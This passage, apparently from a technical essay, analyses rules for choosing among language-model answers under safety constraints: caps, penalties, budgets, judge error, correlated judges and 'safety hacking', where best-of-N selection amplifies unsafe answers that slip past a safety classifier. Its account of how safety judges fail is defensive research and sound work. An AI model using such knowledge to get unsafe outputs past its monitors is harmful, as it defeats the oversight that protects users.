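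Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the gain to mixing, which lets a borderline candidate stay if safer ones offset it. In 55 of the 81 requests they examined, Llama Guard had given safe responses a risk between 0.1 and 0.5, so the strictest cap removed them. Another possible explanation is that Safety Game keeps rewarding lower risk, whereas a filter ignores differences below the cap and picks the most helpful remaining candidate, which may comply with an unsafe request. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because it did not include a linear penalty, which would also reward lower risk but without mixing.

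When the language model judged its own candidates, the outcome depended heavily on the model. With Llama-2-7B, the expected compliance rate (lower is better) was 0.051, compared with 0.272 for the best of six other ranking methods. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the rate was 0.415, worse than all six. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the poor result to badly calibrated scores, since the same rule did well with scores from Llama Guard.

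The choice of rule mattered little on ordinary requests. One test compared Safety Game with best-of-N and a risk cap of 0.1 on 100 prompts, half harmless and half on subjects such as medication or investment. An automated judge preferred each method's answers to a reference answer at least 93% of the time. Almost every candidate had a judged risk below 0.04, so a budget had little risk to shift between answers.

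### Rare and severe failures

An average can also hide a few very bad outcomes. Suppose one model causes a harm of 1 with every answer, and another causes none in 99 answers and a harm of 100 in the hundredth. Both have an expected harm of 1 per answer, so both meet the same budget. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that Safe RLHF limits expected harm but does not specifically address the worst cases. They propose constraining the whole distribution of harm.

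Their standard is first-order stochastic dominance. One model's costs are stochastically smaller than another's if, for every level of cost, the first model is no more likely to exceed it. Equivalently, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the first model's cost is no higher at any quantile (position in the sorted list). A lower average is not enough, because the costs of the worst 1% of answers must be no higher either.

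Exact dominance is hard to train for, so they use a measure of improvement over a reference model:

improvement = ∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, where q runs from 0 to 1. Training must bring the improvement up to a chosen level, κ. An optional weight makes some quantiles count more. For example, putting all the weight on the highest 5% of costs targets their average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

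The measure adds up the new model's improvements at the quantiles where it is better and leaves out the quantiles where it is worse. If the reference model always has a cost of 10, a new model with a cost of 0 in 99% of cases and 10,000 in the rest scores an improvement of 9.9. It would satisfy κ = 9 despite a far worse tail and an average cost of 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance. Their guarantee of lower risk requires that the new model be no worse at any quantile that counts. They say this is typically close to true by the end of training.

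They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. The cost model used in training rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR version, 92% for the version that weighted all quantiles equally, and 88% for one that focused on a single quantile. The CVaR version's costs were lower than Safe RLHF's in the tail but higher on average, which is the trade-off its weighting is meant to produce. The reward model also rated it less helpful.

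On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Those figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference may be chance. A version whose weights rise exponentially toward the highest costs did better, with 28.0% judged less harmful and 19.9% more harmful. The case against relying on averages is sound, but these experiments give only modest evidence that this replacement works better.

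A selector could use the same idea only if its judge scored severity. Judged risk does not measure severity, so neither a cap nor a budget on it limits how bad an unsafe answer can be. If the judge did score severity, a cap on each answer would control the tail more strictly than any average, because the selector could not choose an answer with a judged severity above the cap.

### When permitted risks add up

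A cap on the risk of each answer doesn't limit the total risk over many answers. If 100 answers each have an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over a million answers, each answer would need a risk of about one in a hundred million, far less than a judge could reliably measure. A budget for average risk has the same problem, because the expected number of unsafe answers still grows with use.

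Moral philosophers have debated a similar problem about absolute prohibitions. Kant held that breaking a promise is wrong whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held the same about knowingly punishing an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a theory should say about an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. He considers three answers:

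- **Any risk is enough to forbid the act.** Almost every act has some chance of breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten, so almost nothing is permitted.
- **Only certainty is enough.** Since hardly anything is certain, the prohibition almost never applies.
- **A risk above some threshold t is enough.** Two acts can then each be permitted, whether or not the agent does the other, while doing both is forbidden.

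The third answer violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Jackson and Smith had already raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using a case about two skiers that Tarsney sets out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018). Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier will prevent it. It is right to kill a skier who is doing this deliberately but absolutely forbidden to kill an innocent one. If the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent, each shot is allowed. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 17%, so shooting both is forbidden.

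One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts, so that a second shot becomes wrong once the agent has fired the first. Huemer objects that this rule would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish somebody innocent over millions of trials. If each jury instead counted only its own past risks, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A jury that had previously convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty where another needed 95%.

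Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold differently. They argue that it avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier faces a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold, and shooting the second skier does not increase that chance. On this view, there is no reason to add the two risks together.

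Huemer objects that a threshold on each person's risk gives absurd results when the victims are chosen at random. He imagines a soldier who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent noncombatant. The soldier could instead have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Either act would save many times more lives than it took. With a threshold of 10%, the rule forbids shooting the brother but allows destroying the city, because nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. The paradox also returns when one person faces several risks, though Huemer grants that such cases are rarer.

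The individual view is a reason to prefer a cap to a budget when each answer puts a different person at risk. The person who receives B can complain that 0.16 is too high, and somebody else receiving D does not answer that complaint. The argument is weaker for someone who uses the system every day, because a hundred answers at 1% each give them a 63% chance of receiving at least one unsafe answer. It is also harder to apply when the person at risk is not the user.

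Tarsney uses stochastic dominance, which Chittepu and colleagues apply to costs, to try to explain where a threshold could come from. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. On an absolutist view, keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If the probability of having promised is at least 0.5, helping the friend is at least as likely as going to the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so going to the game is irrational. At 0.49, the game has a slightly better chance of a good outcome, and dominance no longer rules it out. This gives the threshold a principled basis, but Tarsney admits that 0.5 is very lax for serious wrongs. A judge should not convict a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents 0.5 as a minimum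 standard and leaves room for stricter ones.

For the skiers, Tarsney proposes to assess the risk of each choice separately and not the risk of the combination. The agent may then shoot both skiers, because each shot is permitted. But if the agent can only hit both with a single bullet or spare both, firing is one choice with a 17% risk, so it is forbidden. The same bullet would be permitted if the agent could also have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

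Other replies use expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) shows why giving a violation infinite disutility fails to represent an absolute priority. Suppose a doctor can cure a patient with any of three drugs, whose risks of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If a fatal reaction has infinite disutility, the theory ranks the three drugs as equally good, because any positive probability times infinity is infinity.

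*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) argues that orthodox expected utility theory can nevertheless answer the critics. Its example is the view that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Finite numbers can represent this view if the total badness of headaches approaches a ceiling. Suppose a death counts as 100 and any number of headaches together counts as less than 50. A certain death is then worse than any number of headaches, but a 1% risk of death counts as only 1, so enough headaches can outweigh it. The drawback is that once there are very many headaches, each additional one hardly matters.

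Smith instead treats deaths and headaches as separate dimensions of value and ignores sufficiently small risks. He takes both ideas from Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities Under Risk* (2018). The first lets the doctor prefer the safest drug, and the second lets someone drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache despite the remote chance of a fatal accident. Since many negligible probabilities can add up to a serious one, Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is.

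Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a probability p of violation has a weight of p × W. This is the linear penalty, with W in place of λ. It has no threshold, and a hundred independent risks of 1% weigh as much as one certain violation. W can be very large, so that only extreme benefits outweigh a serious wrong. Tarsney thinks this kind of view loses most of what made the prohibition distinctive, since a large enough benefit could justify even a certain violation. An operator who uses a linear penalty accepts the same consequence.

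## What the judge's mistakes do to each rule

Caps, penalties and budgets all act on the judge's estimate of risk, which can be wrong. To see how much this matters, suppose the risks in the example pool are the true probabilities that each answer is unsafe, and the judge's estimate of each one has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05.

### Random error near the cap

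B's risk is 0.06 above the cap of 0.10, so B passes if the judge underestimates it by at least 0.06, or 1.2 standard deviations. This happens 11.5% of the time. C's risk is only 0.01 below the cap, so an overestimate of 0.2 standard deviations is enough to exclude it, which happens 42% of the time. Feasibility-first selection then gives these results:

| Answer returned | How often |
|---|---|
| B | 11.5% |
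| C | 51.3% |
| D | 35.2% |
| R, or nothing | 2.0% |

C is the right choice under the cap, but the system returns it only about half the time. Most of the mistakes make the system too cautious. The returned answers have an average risk of 0.072 and an average quality of 5.2, compared with 0.09 and 5.5 for C.

For the filter, an error's position relative to the cap matters more than its size. If the judge rated A's risk at 0.20 instead of 0.60, A would still fail, but an error of 0.011 is enough to exclude C. The filter is therefore least reliable when the best answers have risks close to the cap.

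### How a penalty scales the error

A penalty multiplies the judge's error by λ. At λ = 41.7, the weight at which B and C tie under the rectified penalty, an error of one standard deviation changes a score by 2.1 quality points. People would prefer an answer with a 2.1-point quality lead about 89% of the time.

The next table shows how often B beats C under the rectified penalty, in cases where the judge puts C within the cap:

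| Rule | One standard deviation of error, in quality points | B beats C |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |
| λ = 30 | 1.5 | 68% |
| λ = 41.7 | 2.1 | 50% |
| λ = 100 | 5 | 24% |
| λ = 1,000 | 50 | 12.5% |
| Feasibility-first | – | 11.5% |

With a weight of 1,000, the system picks B only if B's judged violation is below 0.0025, which is almost the same as requiring B to pass the cap. A very large weight therefore makes the penalty nearly as sensitive as the filter to small judging errors near the cap. With a weight of 10, the judge's errors rarely change the choice, but the system almost always returns B, whose true risk is above the cap.

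A moderate weight limits the loss from each mistake. For example, under the linear penalty with λ = 20, the true scores are 4.8 for B and 3.7 for C. Random error puts C ahead of B about 22% of the time, but choosing C then loses only 1.1 points of expected value. A small error can change the choice only when two scores are close, so the loss is small. Under the filter, an error of 0.011 on C can replace it with a worse answer, with no limit on how much worse.

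This argument depends on λ matching the actual severity of harm. If the operator sets λ too low, the rule will reliably return answers that are too risky, and a more accurate judge will not help.

### Tolerances and safety margins

A tolerance of 0.05 raises the effective cap to 0.15. C then wrongly fails only 11.5% of the time, but B wrongly passes 42% of the time, the reverse of their error rates without the tolerance. The cutoff is as sharp as before, so a tolerance only exchanges wrongful exclusions for wrongful passes.

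An operator who cares more about wrongful passes can leave a safety margin, which means applying a cap stricter than the one that matters. Safety Game does something similar when it tightens its budget to allow for error. The table shows what a margin costs in the example pool:

| Cap applied | B passes | C fails | D fails | B, C and D all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (tolerance of 0.05) | 42.1% | 11.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
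| 0.10 | 11.5% | 42.1% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.08 (margin of 0.02) | 5.5% | 57.9% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 (margin of 0.05) | 1.4% | 78.8% | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Reducing B's chance of passing to 1.4% also excludes C about four times in five, and in about a fifth of cases only the refusal is left in the pool. A stricter guarantee excludes even more answers. For an answer just above the true cap of 0.10 to pass no more than 5% of the time, the margin must be 1.64 standard deviations, or about 0.08. That lowers the cap to 0.02, which about half of all answers like D would fail.

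The required margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the judge's error, so halving that error halves the margin. A better judge therefore also improves quality for an operator with a strict cap.

To set the margin, the operator can label a sample of answers and lower the cap until few unsafe ones pass. But the labels may also be wrong. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) studies a related statistical method that aims to select candidates whose unseen value exceeds a threshold, while keeping the expected share of wrong selections below a target. The method uses labeled examples to set its selection cutoff.

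In simulations, labels that tended to be too high pushed the share of wrong selections above the target, while labels that tended to be too low made the method miss many good candidates. Even noise that averaged zero reduced the method's power to find good candidates by more than 20%. For a safety margin, the most dangerous labels come from reviewers who lean toward rating outputs as safe. Careless but unbiased labels are more likely to make the cap too strict.

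### How often real judges are wrong

The normal error in the example is convenient, but real judges have their own habits. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave the same test to a range of judges. It contains about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful and half benign, and the judge has to decide whether to flag each one. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed |
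|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

As a filter, Llama-3.1-8B would discard most of the good answers, while OLMo-2-7B would let through more than half of the harmful ones. Even gpt-5.4-mini would let through about one harmful item in five. Hu also found that dedicated safety classifiers raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several miss more harmful content outside the categories they were designed for.

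A classifier's miss rate can vary widely between test sets. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 12.5% of the harmful answers in HarmBench but 69.2% of those in Safe RLHF's data, with an average miss rate of 43.3% over five test sets. An operator who looked only at the HarmBench figure would greatly underestimate how many harmful answers the classifier misses on other kinds of prompts.

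These judges are small, and stronger ones exist. To check the test's labels, Hu had gpt-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, given each benchmark's policy. Their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, which is roughly 94% raw agreement with equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The 150 items were not the full test set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a stronger model with a written policy makes considerably fewer mistakes. Using such a model to judge every candidate costs more, however.

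Judges are also often overconfident. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were more confident than their accuracy justified. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each estimate by a constant chosen for each model. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Overconfidence affects the rules differently. Suppose that the right constant is 2, so that the judge's log-odds are twice as large as they should be:

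| Answer | True risk | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

With a cap of 0.10, B now passes every time. But the order of the answers hasn't changed, so an operator who discovers the problem can restore the original choices by moving the cap to 0.012 on the reported scale. A penalty is harder to repair. The reported gap in risk between B and C has shrunk from 0.07 to 0.025, while the gap between A and B has grown from 0.44 to 0.66. No single value of λ can correct both gaps, so the operator has to recalibrate the risk estimates.

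### Judging the same answer again

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average judgment falls with the square root of the number of judgments, so averaging four halves it to 0.025. B then passes 0.8% of the time, but C still fails 34% of the time because it is close to the cap. Reducing C's failure rate to 2.3% would take 100 judgments.

Real judgments are far from independent. When Hu ran the models in the main comparison with three random seeds, their error rates hardly changed (standard deviation at most 0.012). Each model chose its most probable verdict every time, so running it again mostly repeated the same mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same problem in judges that compare two answers. Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts in the study (test-retest score 0.992), but it was also among the judges most likely to favor an answer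 because of its position.

Repeating a judgment is more useful when verdicts vary randomly, but only for some answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges repeatedly on 29 tasks at a setting that allows random variation. On many tasks the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to a coin flip. Repeated judging can therefore expose uncertain verdicts, but not stable verdicts that are wrong.

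Using different models as judges helps more, though less than the number of judges suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped much, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

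If errors in judged risk were correlated as strongly as in the nine-judge panel, using nine judges would reduce their standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.034. B would then pass 3.8% of the time and C would fail 38% of the time. With nine independent judges, those figures would be 0.02% and 27%. A panel therefore helps, but an operator who calculates the safety margin as if the judges were independent will make it much too small.

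### Where to spend repeated evaluations

Engineers face a similar problem, called ranking and selection, when they choose among designs using noisy simulations. Each run gives a rough estimate of a design's performance and of whether it meets the constraints. According to *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026), some existing procedures first check every design for feasibility and then choose the best of those that appear feasible, much like a filter followed by ranking. With the study's approach, a decision-maker can also consider several thresholds at once, which would suit an operator who is unsure of the cap.

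Hunter and Pasupathy, in *Optimal Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets*, list the ways in which such a procedure can go wrong. The best feasible design may appear infeasible. Otherwise, another design has to beat it:

- A feasible but worse design has to appear better than it is.
- A better but infeasible design only has to appear feasible.
- A design that is both worse and infeasible needs both errors at once.

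In the example pool, C is the best feasible answer. D and R would need an error in their quality scores to beat it, while A and B would need an error in their judged risk.

*Closed-Form Sampling Laws for Stochastically Constrained Simulation Optimization on Large Finite Sets* (Pujowidianto, Hunter and colleagues, 2012) shows how to divide a fixed number of runs among designs so that the chance of a wrong choice falls as fast as possible. When there are many designs, each one other than the best feasible design should get a share inversely proportional to a score that measures how large an error would cause it to be chosen. With independent normal errors, the score is half the sum of the squares of two gaps, both in standard deviations: how much worse the design is than the best feasible one, and how far it is over the limit. The first gap is zero if the design is better than the best feasible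 one, and the second is zero if it is within the limit.

Suppose the quality scores also come from a noisy judge, with a standard deviation of one point. This is how the rule would divide the evaluations not spent on C:

| Answer | Gap in quality | Gap in feasibility | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 50 | 1% |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 58% |
| D | 1.5 | 0 | 1.125 | 37% |
| R | 4.5 | 0 | 10.1 | 4% |

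Most of the effort goes to B, the near miss, and almost none to A, which is obviously over the cap. When there are many candidates, C should get far more evaluations than any single rival, because an error about C affects every comparison. The formula is exact only in the limit of many candidates, so the shares for five answers are only a guide. It also assumes that each repeat run gives new information. If the judge would repeat its last verdict, the operator should use a different judge for the extra evaluations, or have a person check the leading answer and its closest rival.

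### Why the lowest estimate is too low

A larger pool also makes the lowest judged risk more likely to be too low, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose the model draws 16 answers with the same true risk. Their judged risks differ only by chance, so a rule that picks the lowest judged risk picks the answer whose risk the judge has underestimated most. On average, the lowest of 16 independent normal estimates is about 1.8 standard deviations too low, or 0.09 in the example.

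If all 16 answers have B's true risk of 0.16, the lowest judged risk will therefore average about 0.07, well below the cap. Each answer has an 11.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.885¹⁶, or 86%, even though none of them actually meets the cap. The judge is as accurate as before, but it now has 16 chances to make a mistake, and selection favors the answers whose risk it underestimates.

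Pure priority is fully exposed to this effect because it always selects the answer with the lowest estimated risk. A cap doesn't always select that answer, but answers like B that pass the cap have risk estimates that are 0.08 too low on average. A linear penalty also favors answers whose risk is underestimated, more strongly as λ grows.

One remedy is to judge the winner again and use only the new estimate. If the new error is independent, the estimate is unbiased, and an answer like B passes the second check only 11.5% of the time. This requires one extra judgment per prompt instead of one per candidate. A judge that misses the same problems as the first will pass the same answer again, so the second judge should be as different from the first as possible.

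### Safety hacking

The quality score can make the judge's mistakes much worse. Wachi and colleagues analyze this effect in constrained best-of-N. They use the term "safety hacking" for returning an answer that passes the judge but is actually unsafe, and they separate it into two stages:

- **Contamination.** The judge passes some unsafe answers, which join the safe ones in the ranking.
- **Amplification.** The ranking picks those unsafe answers more often than their share of the passing answers would suggest.

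The amount of contamination depends on the judge and on how many safe answers the model writes. Amplification depends on which answers get the very highest quality scores. To measure this, take any quality level t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the judge and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. The probability of safety hacking with N draws is then at least

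(1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

This is the chance that no safe passing answer scores above t while at least one unsafe passing answer does. The unsafe answer must then win. The same reasoning gives an upper limit:

1 − (1 − b)ᴺ + (1 − a − b)ᴺ

An unsafe answer cannot win if some safe passing answer scores above t and no unsafe one does. The chance that an unsafe answer wins is therefore at most one minus the probability of this happening. The upper and lower limits can use different values of t, and choosing the best value for each gives the tightest range.

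Suppose that no safe answer scores above t, but 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the judge and score above t. The probability of safety hacking is then at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. If the safe answers have the advantage instead, with a = 5% and b = 0.01%, the probability with 100 draws is at most 1.6%.

A second theorem gives a condition under which safety hacking becomes certain as N grows. There must be a quality level, which can rise with N, above which the expected number of safe passing answers falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe passing answers grows without limit. The unsafe answers must therefore make up nearly all the passing answers with the very highest quality scores, but they can be arbitrarily rare overall.

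High average accuracy does not prevent this. Wachi and colleagues prove it with a model that can write only two answers, one safe and one unsafe, both of which pass. The unsafe answer appears with probability ε and has a slightly higher quality score. As ε approaches zero, so do the average errors of the judge and the reward model. But the system returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears in the pool of N answers, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability reaches 95% with 3,000 draws.

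### The toy experiment

A simulation shows the effect with less extreme assumptions. In it, 39% of answers are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the judge correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe passing answers have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones.

With one draw, 2.3% of the returned answers are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average true quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. A pool of that size contains about 3,200 safe answers that pass and 82 unsafe ones that pass. The highest score is typically about 1.5 among the safe answers and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones, because the errors in the unsafe answers' scores are much larger.

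Control runs confirm the explanation. When the system chose at random among the passing answers, the unsafe share stayed close to its starting level, so a larger pool doesn't raise that share without the ranking. When the reward model's errors were equally small for safe and unsafe answers, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 draws. When its errors on unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, safety hacking reached 70% at 8,192 draws.

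The simulated judge gives safe answers a risk of 0.05 and unsafe ones 0.10, so both fall below the cap of 0.20. Lowering the cap to 0.08 would remove every unsafe answer. Real judges are unlikely to separate the two groups so neatly, but checking whether a stricter cap would help is still a sensible first step.

### The language-model experiment

Wachi and colleagues then looked for the effect in their pools of 256 real answers, using 714 of the 893 harmful prompts. An answer passed if its Llama Guard risk score was 0.05 or less, and they used the HarmBench classifier to determine whether it was actually unsafe. They ranked the passing answers once with the Beaver reward model and once with Skywork, keeping the answers and safety verdicts the same.

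An unsafe answer can win in two ways: either no safe answer passes, or a safe one passes but has a lower quality score. The table separates them, as percentages of the cases in which the system returned an answer:

| Reward model and pool size | Unsafe answers returned | No safe answer passed | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Beaver, N = 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
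| Skywork, N = 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

A larger pool is more likely to contain a safe answer that passes the filter. Choosing the highest-scoring answer more than cancels this benefit with Beaver but not with Skywork, where the larger pool is safer than a single draw. The filter is identical in both cases, so an operator cannot tell how safe the system is by testing the filter alone.

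One likely reason for the difference is that the reward models measure different things. Beaver is the helpfulness model from Safe RLHF, so it may give a high score to an answer that complies with a harmful request. Separating quality from safety makes the rules easier to understand, but the quality score then does not help reject unsafe answers that the judge misses. Wachi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

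The increase also appeared with a different filter. With ShieldGemma (Google's safety classifier) and Beaver, the share of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. When both safe and unsafe answers passed, an unsafe one had the highest score 35% of the time. The system also abstained less often with the larger pool, returning nothing for 14.2% of single draws but only 1.3% of full pools.

The rise of three or four percentage points is far smaller than the one in the simulation, and the prompts were all harmful requests, where unsafe answers are common. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the "unsafe" answers may have been harmless. The experiment is good evidence that the reward model affects how many unsafe answers get through, but it does not show that the theorem's extreme outcome is close in practice, because the theorem concerns pools that grow without limit.

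### Limiting concentration

Since amplification comes from always taking the highest score, one remedy is to choose less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues measure how aggressive a rule is by comparing it with a random choice among the passing answers. If the random choice returns answer y with probability p(y) and the rule returns it with probability π(y), the concentration is

K = Σ π(y)² / p(y)

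A random choice has K = 1, and K grows as the rule favors a smaller set of answers. If κ is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, then

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ √((K − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

For κ = 1% and K = 2, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most about 11%, however large the pool. For constrained best-of-N, K is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, if every answer passes and no scores tie. With 256 draws, K is then about 128, and the formula allows any probability up to 100%.

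The method they propose, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps K within a fixed limit. It works in four steps:

1. Discard the answers that fail the judge.
2. Clip extreme quality scores to a fixed range.
3. Give each remaining answer a weight of max(0, (q − c)/β), where c is the level that makes the weights average 1.
4. Draw one answer at random in proportion to the weights.

The setting β controls how cautious the method is, and K is at most 1 plus the width of the score range divided by β. In the example pool, C, D and R pass. With β = 3, the method returns C 56% of the time, D 39% and R 6%. With β = 1, it returns C 75% of the time and D 25%, and with β = 0.5 it always returns C.

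In the simulation with β = 1, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size, and true quality stayed near 0.79. With β = 0.02, which is close to taking the highest score, the unsafe share reached 15.2% at 8,192 draws.

With real answers, the result depended on the reward model. Under Beaver, pessimistic sampling stayed closer to the rate for a random choice than constrained best-of-N did. Under Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time with 256 draws, compared with 6.8% for plain constrained best-of-N. This can happen because the formula limits the distance from κ in both directions, which prevents a rule from doing much better than a random choice as well as much worse. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, and pessimistic sampling lost part of that advantage.

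Staying close to a random choice among the passing answers also cannot remove contamination. If 9% of the passing answers are unsafe, the method returns unsafe answers about 9% of the time. An operator can find out which reward models make this worse by having people label the highest-scoring passing answers. A random sample of passing answers would measure the contamination rate, but it would contain too few high-scoring answers to show whether a reward model amplifies it.

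### What is known about best-of-N with a flawed reward

Similar results hold without any safety filter. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison model. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √N · e

where e is the reward model's typical error and C measures how rarely the language model writes the kind of answer the comparison model would give. As N grows, the first term falls because good answers become easier to find, and the second rises because overrated ones do too. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow this way, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

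Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, has a guarantee that does not get worse as N grows. On their measure of quality, no other method can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor. Wachi and colleagues adapt this method by adding a safety filter.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. Sriraman and Block measure quality by how often people would prefer the chosen answer to a typical one, and they judge the reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen. It can still go wrong when N is too large, so they propose a variant that avoids this. They also prove that the earlier pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than their variant.

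Their criticism matters for safety selection because pessimistic sampling, like a penalty, depends on the size of the quality scores. An operator who changes the reward model may have to reset β and the clipping range, a step that constrained best-of-N does not require.

A simpler precaution is to limit N. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm on GSM8K that the score keeps rising with N after accuracy has peaked, so it can't be used to decide when to stop increasing N. They estimate the real benefit of each N from a sample of answers with known outcomes, then choose the N with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence. If no improvement is certain enough, they use a single draw. An operator could apply the same method to the share of unsafe answers.

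### Whether a penalty would avoid the problem

Wachi and colleagues did not test penalty selection, but much of their theory applies to it because their proof works for any score that the system maximizes. If every answer passes and the score is q − λs, the same limits hold, with a and b now describing how many safe and unsafe answers have a penalized score above t. If unsafe answers dominate the very highest penalized scores, the system will almost certainly return an unsafe answer when the pool is large enough.

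A larger pool also worsens a known weakness of penalties, because it is more likely to contain an answer that the judge correctly flags as dangerous but that the reward model overrates by enough to outweigh the penalty.

But the linear penalty works better than the filter among answers that pass. In the simulation, the unsafe passing answers have a judged risk 0.05 higher than the safe ones, a difference that the filter ignores. With λ = 50, the linear penalty subtracts an extra 2.5 points from them, which would reduce the share of unsafe answers at 8,192 draws from 99.96% to roughly 0.6%. The rectified penalty would not help here, because both groups are within the cap and it subtracts nothing from either. An operator could combine the two approaches by filtering first and then ranking the passing answers by q − λs, which excludes obviously dangerous answers and still uses small differences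 in judged risk.

Combining a cap with a penalty works only if the judge gives unsafe answers at least slightly higher risk scores than safe ones. If it scores a harmful answer near zero, the answer passes any reasonable cap and receives almost no penalty. Only a different judge or a low score from the reward model can then keep that answer from being selected.

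## When few candidates are safe

In the example pool, the system can reject B and still return an acceptable answer, C or D. For some prompts, the model rarely writes an acceptable answer, and which candidates are in the pool can then matter more than the selection rule.

### How many draws it takes to find a safe answer

Let p be the chance that one draw is truly safe. If the draws are independent, all N of them are unsafe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a pool to contain at least one safe answer 95% of the time, that probability can be at most 0.05, which means:

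N ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

| p | Draws needed for a 95% chance of a safe answer | Chance that 16 draws are all unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 85% |

When p is small, finding an answer takes about 3/p draws, so one that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

A refusal counts as truly safe, so p can be close to 1 for a model that never gives a useful safe answer. An operator who wants answers like C and D should work out p for those answers alone, and it may be far lower.

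### Why an average p misleads

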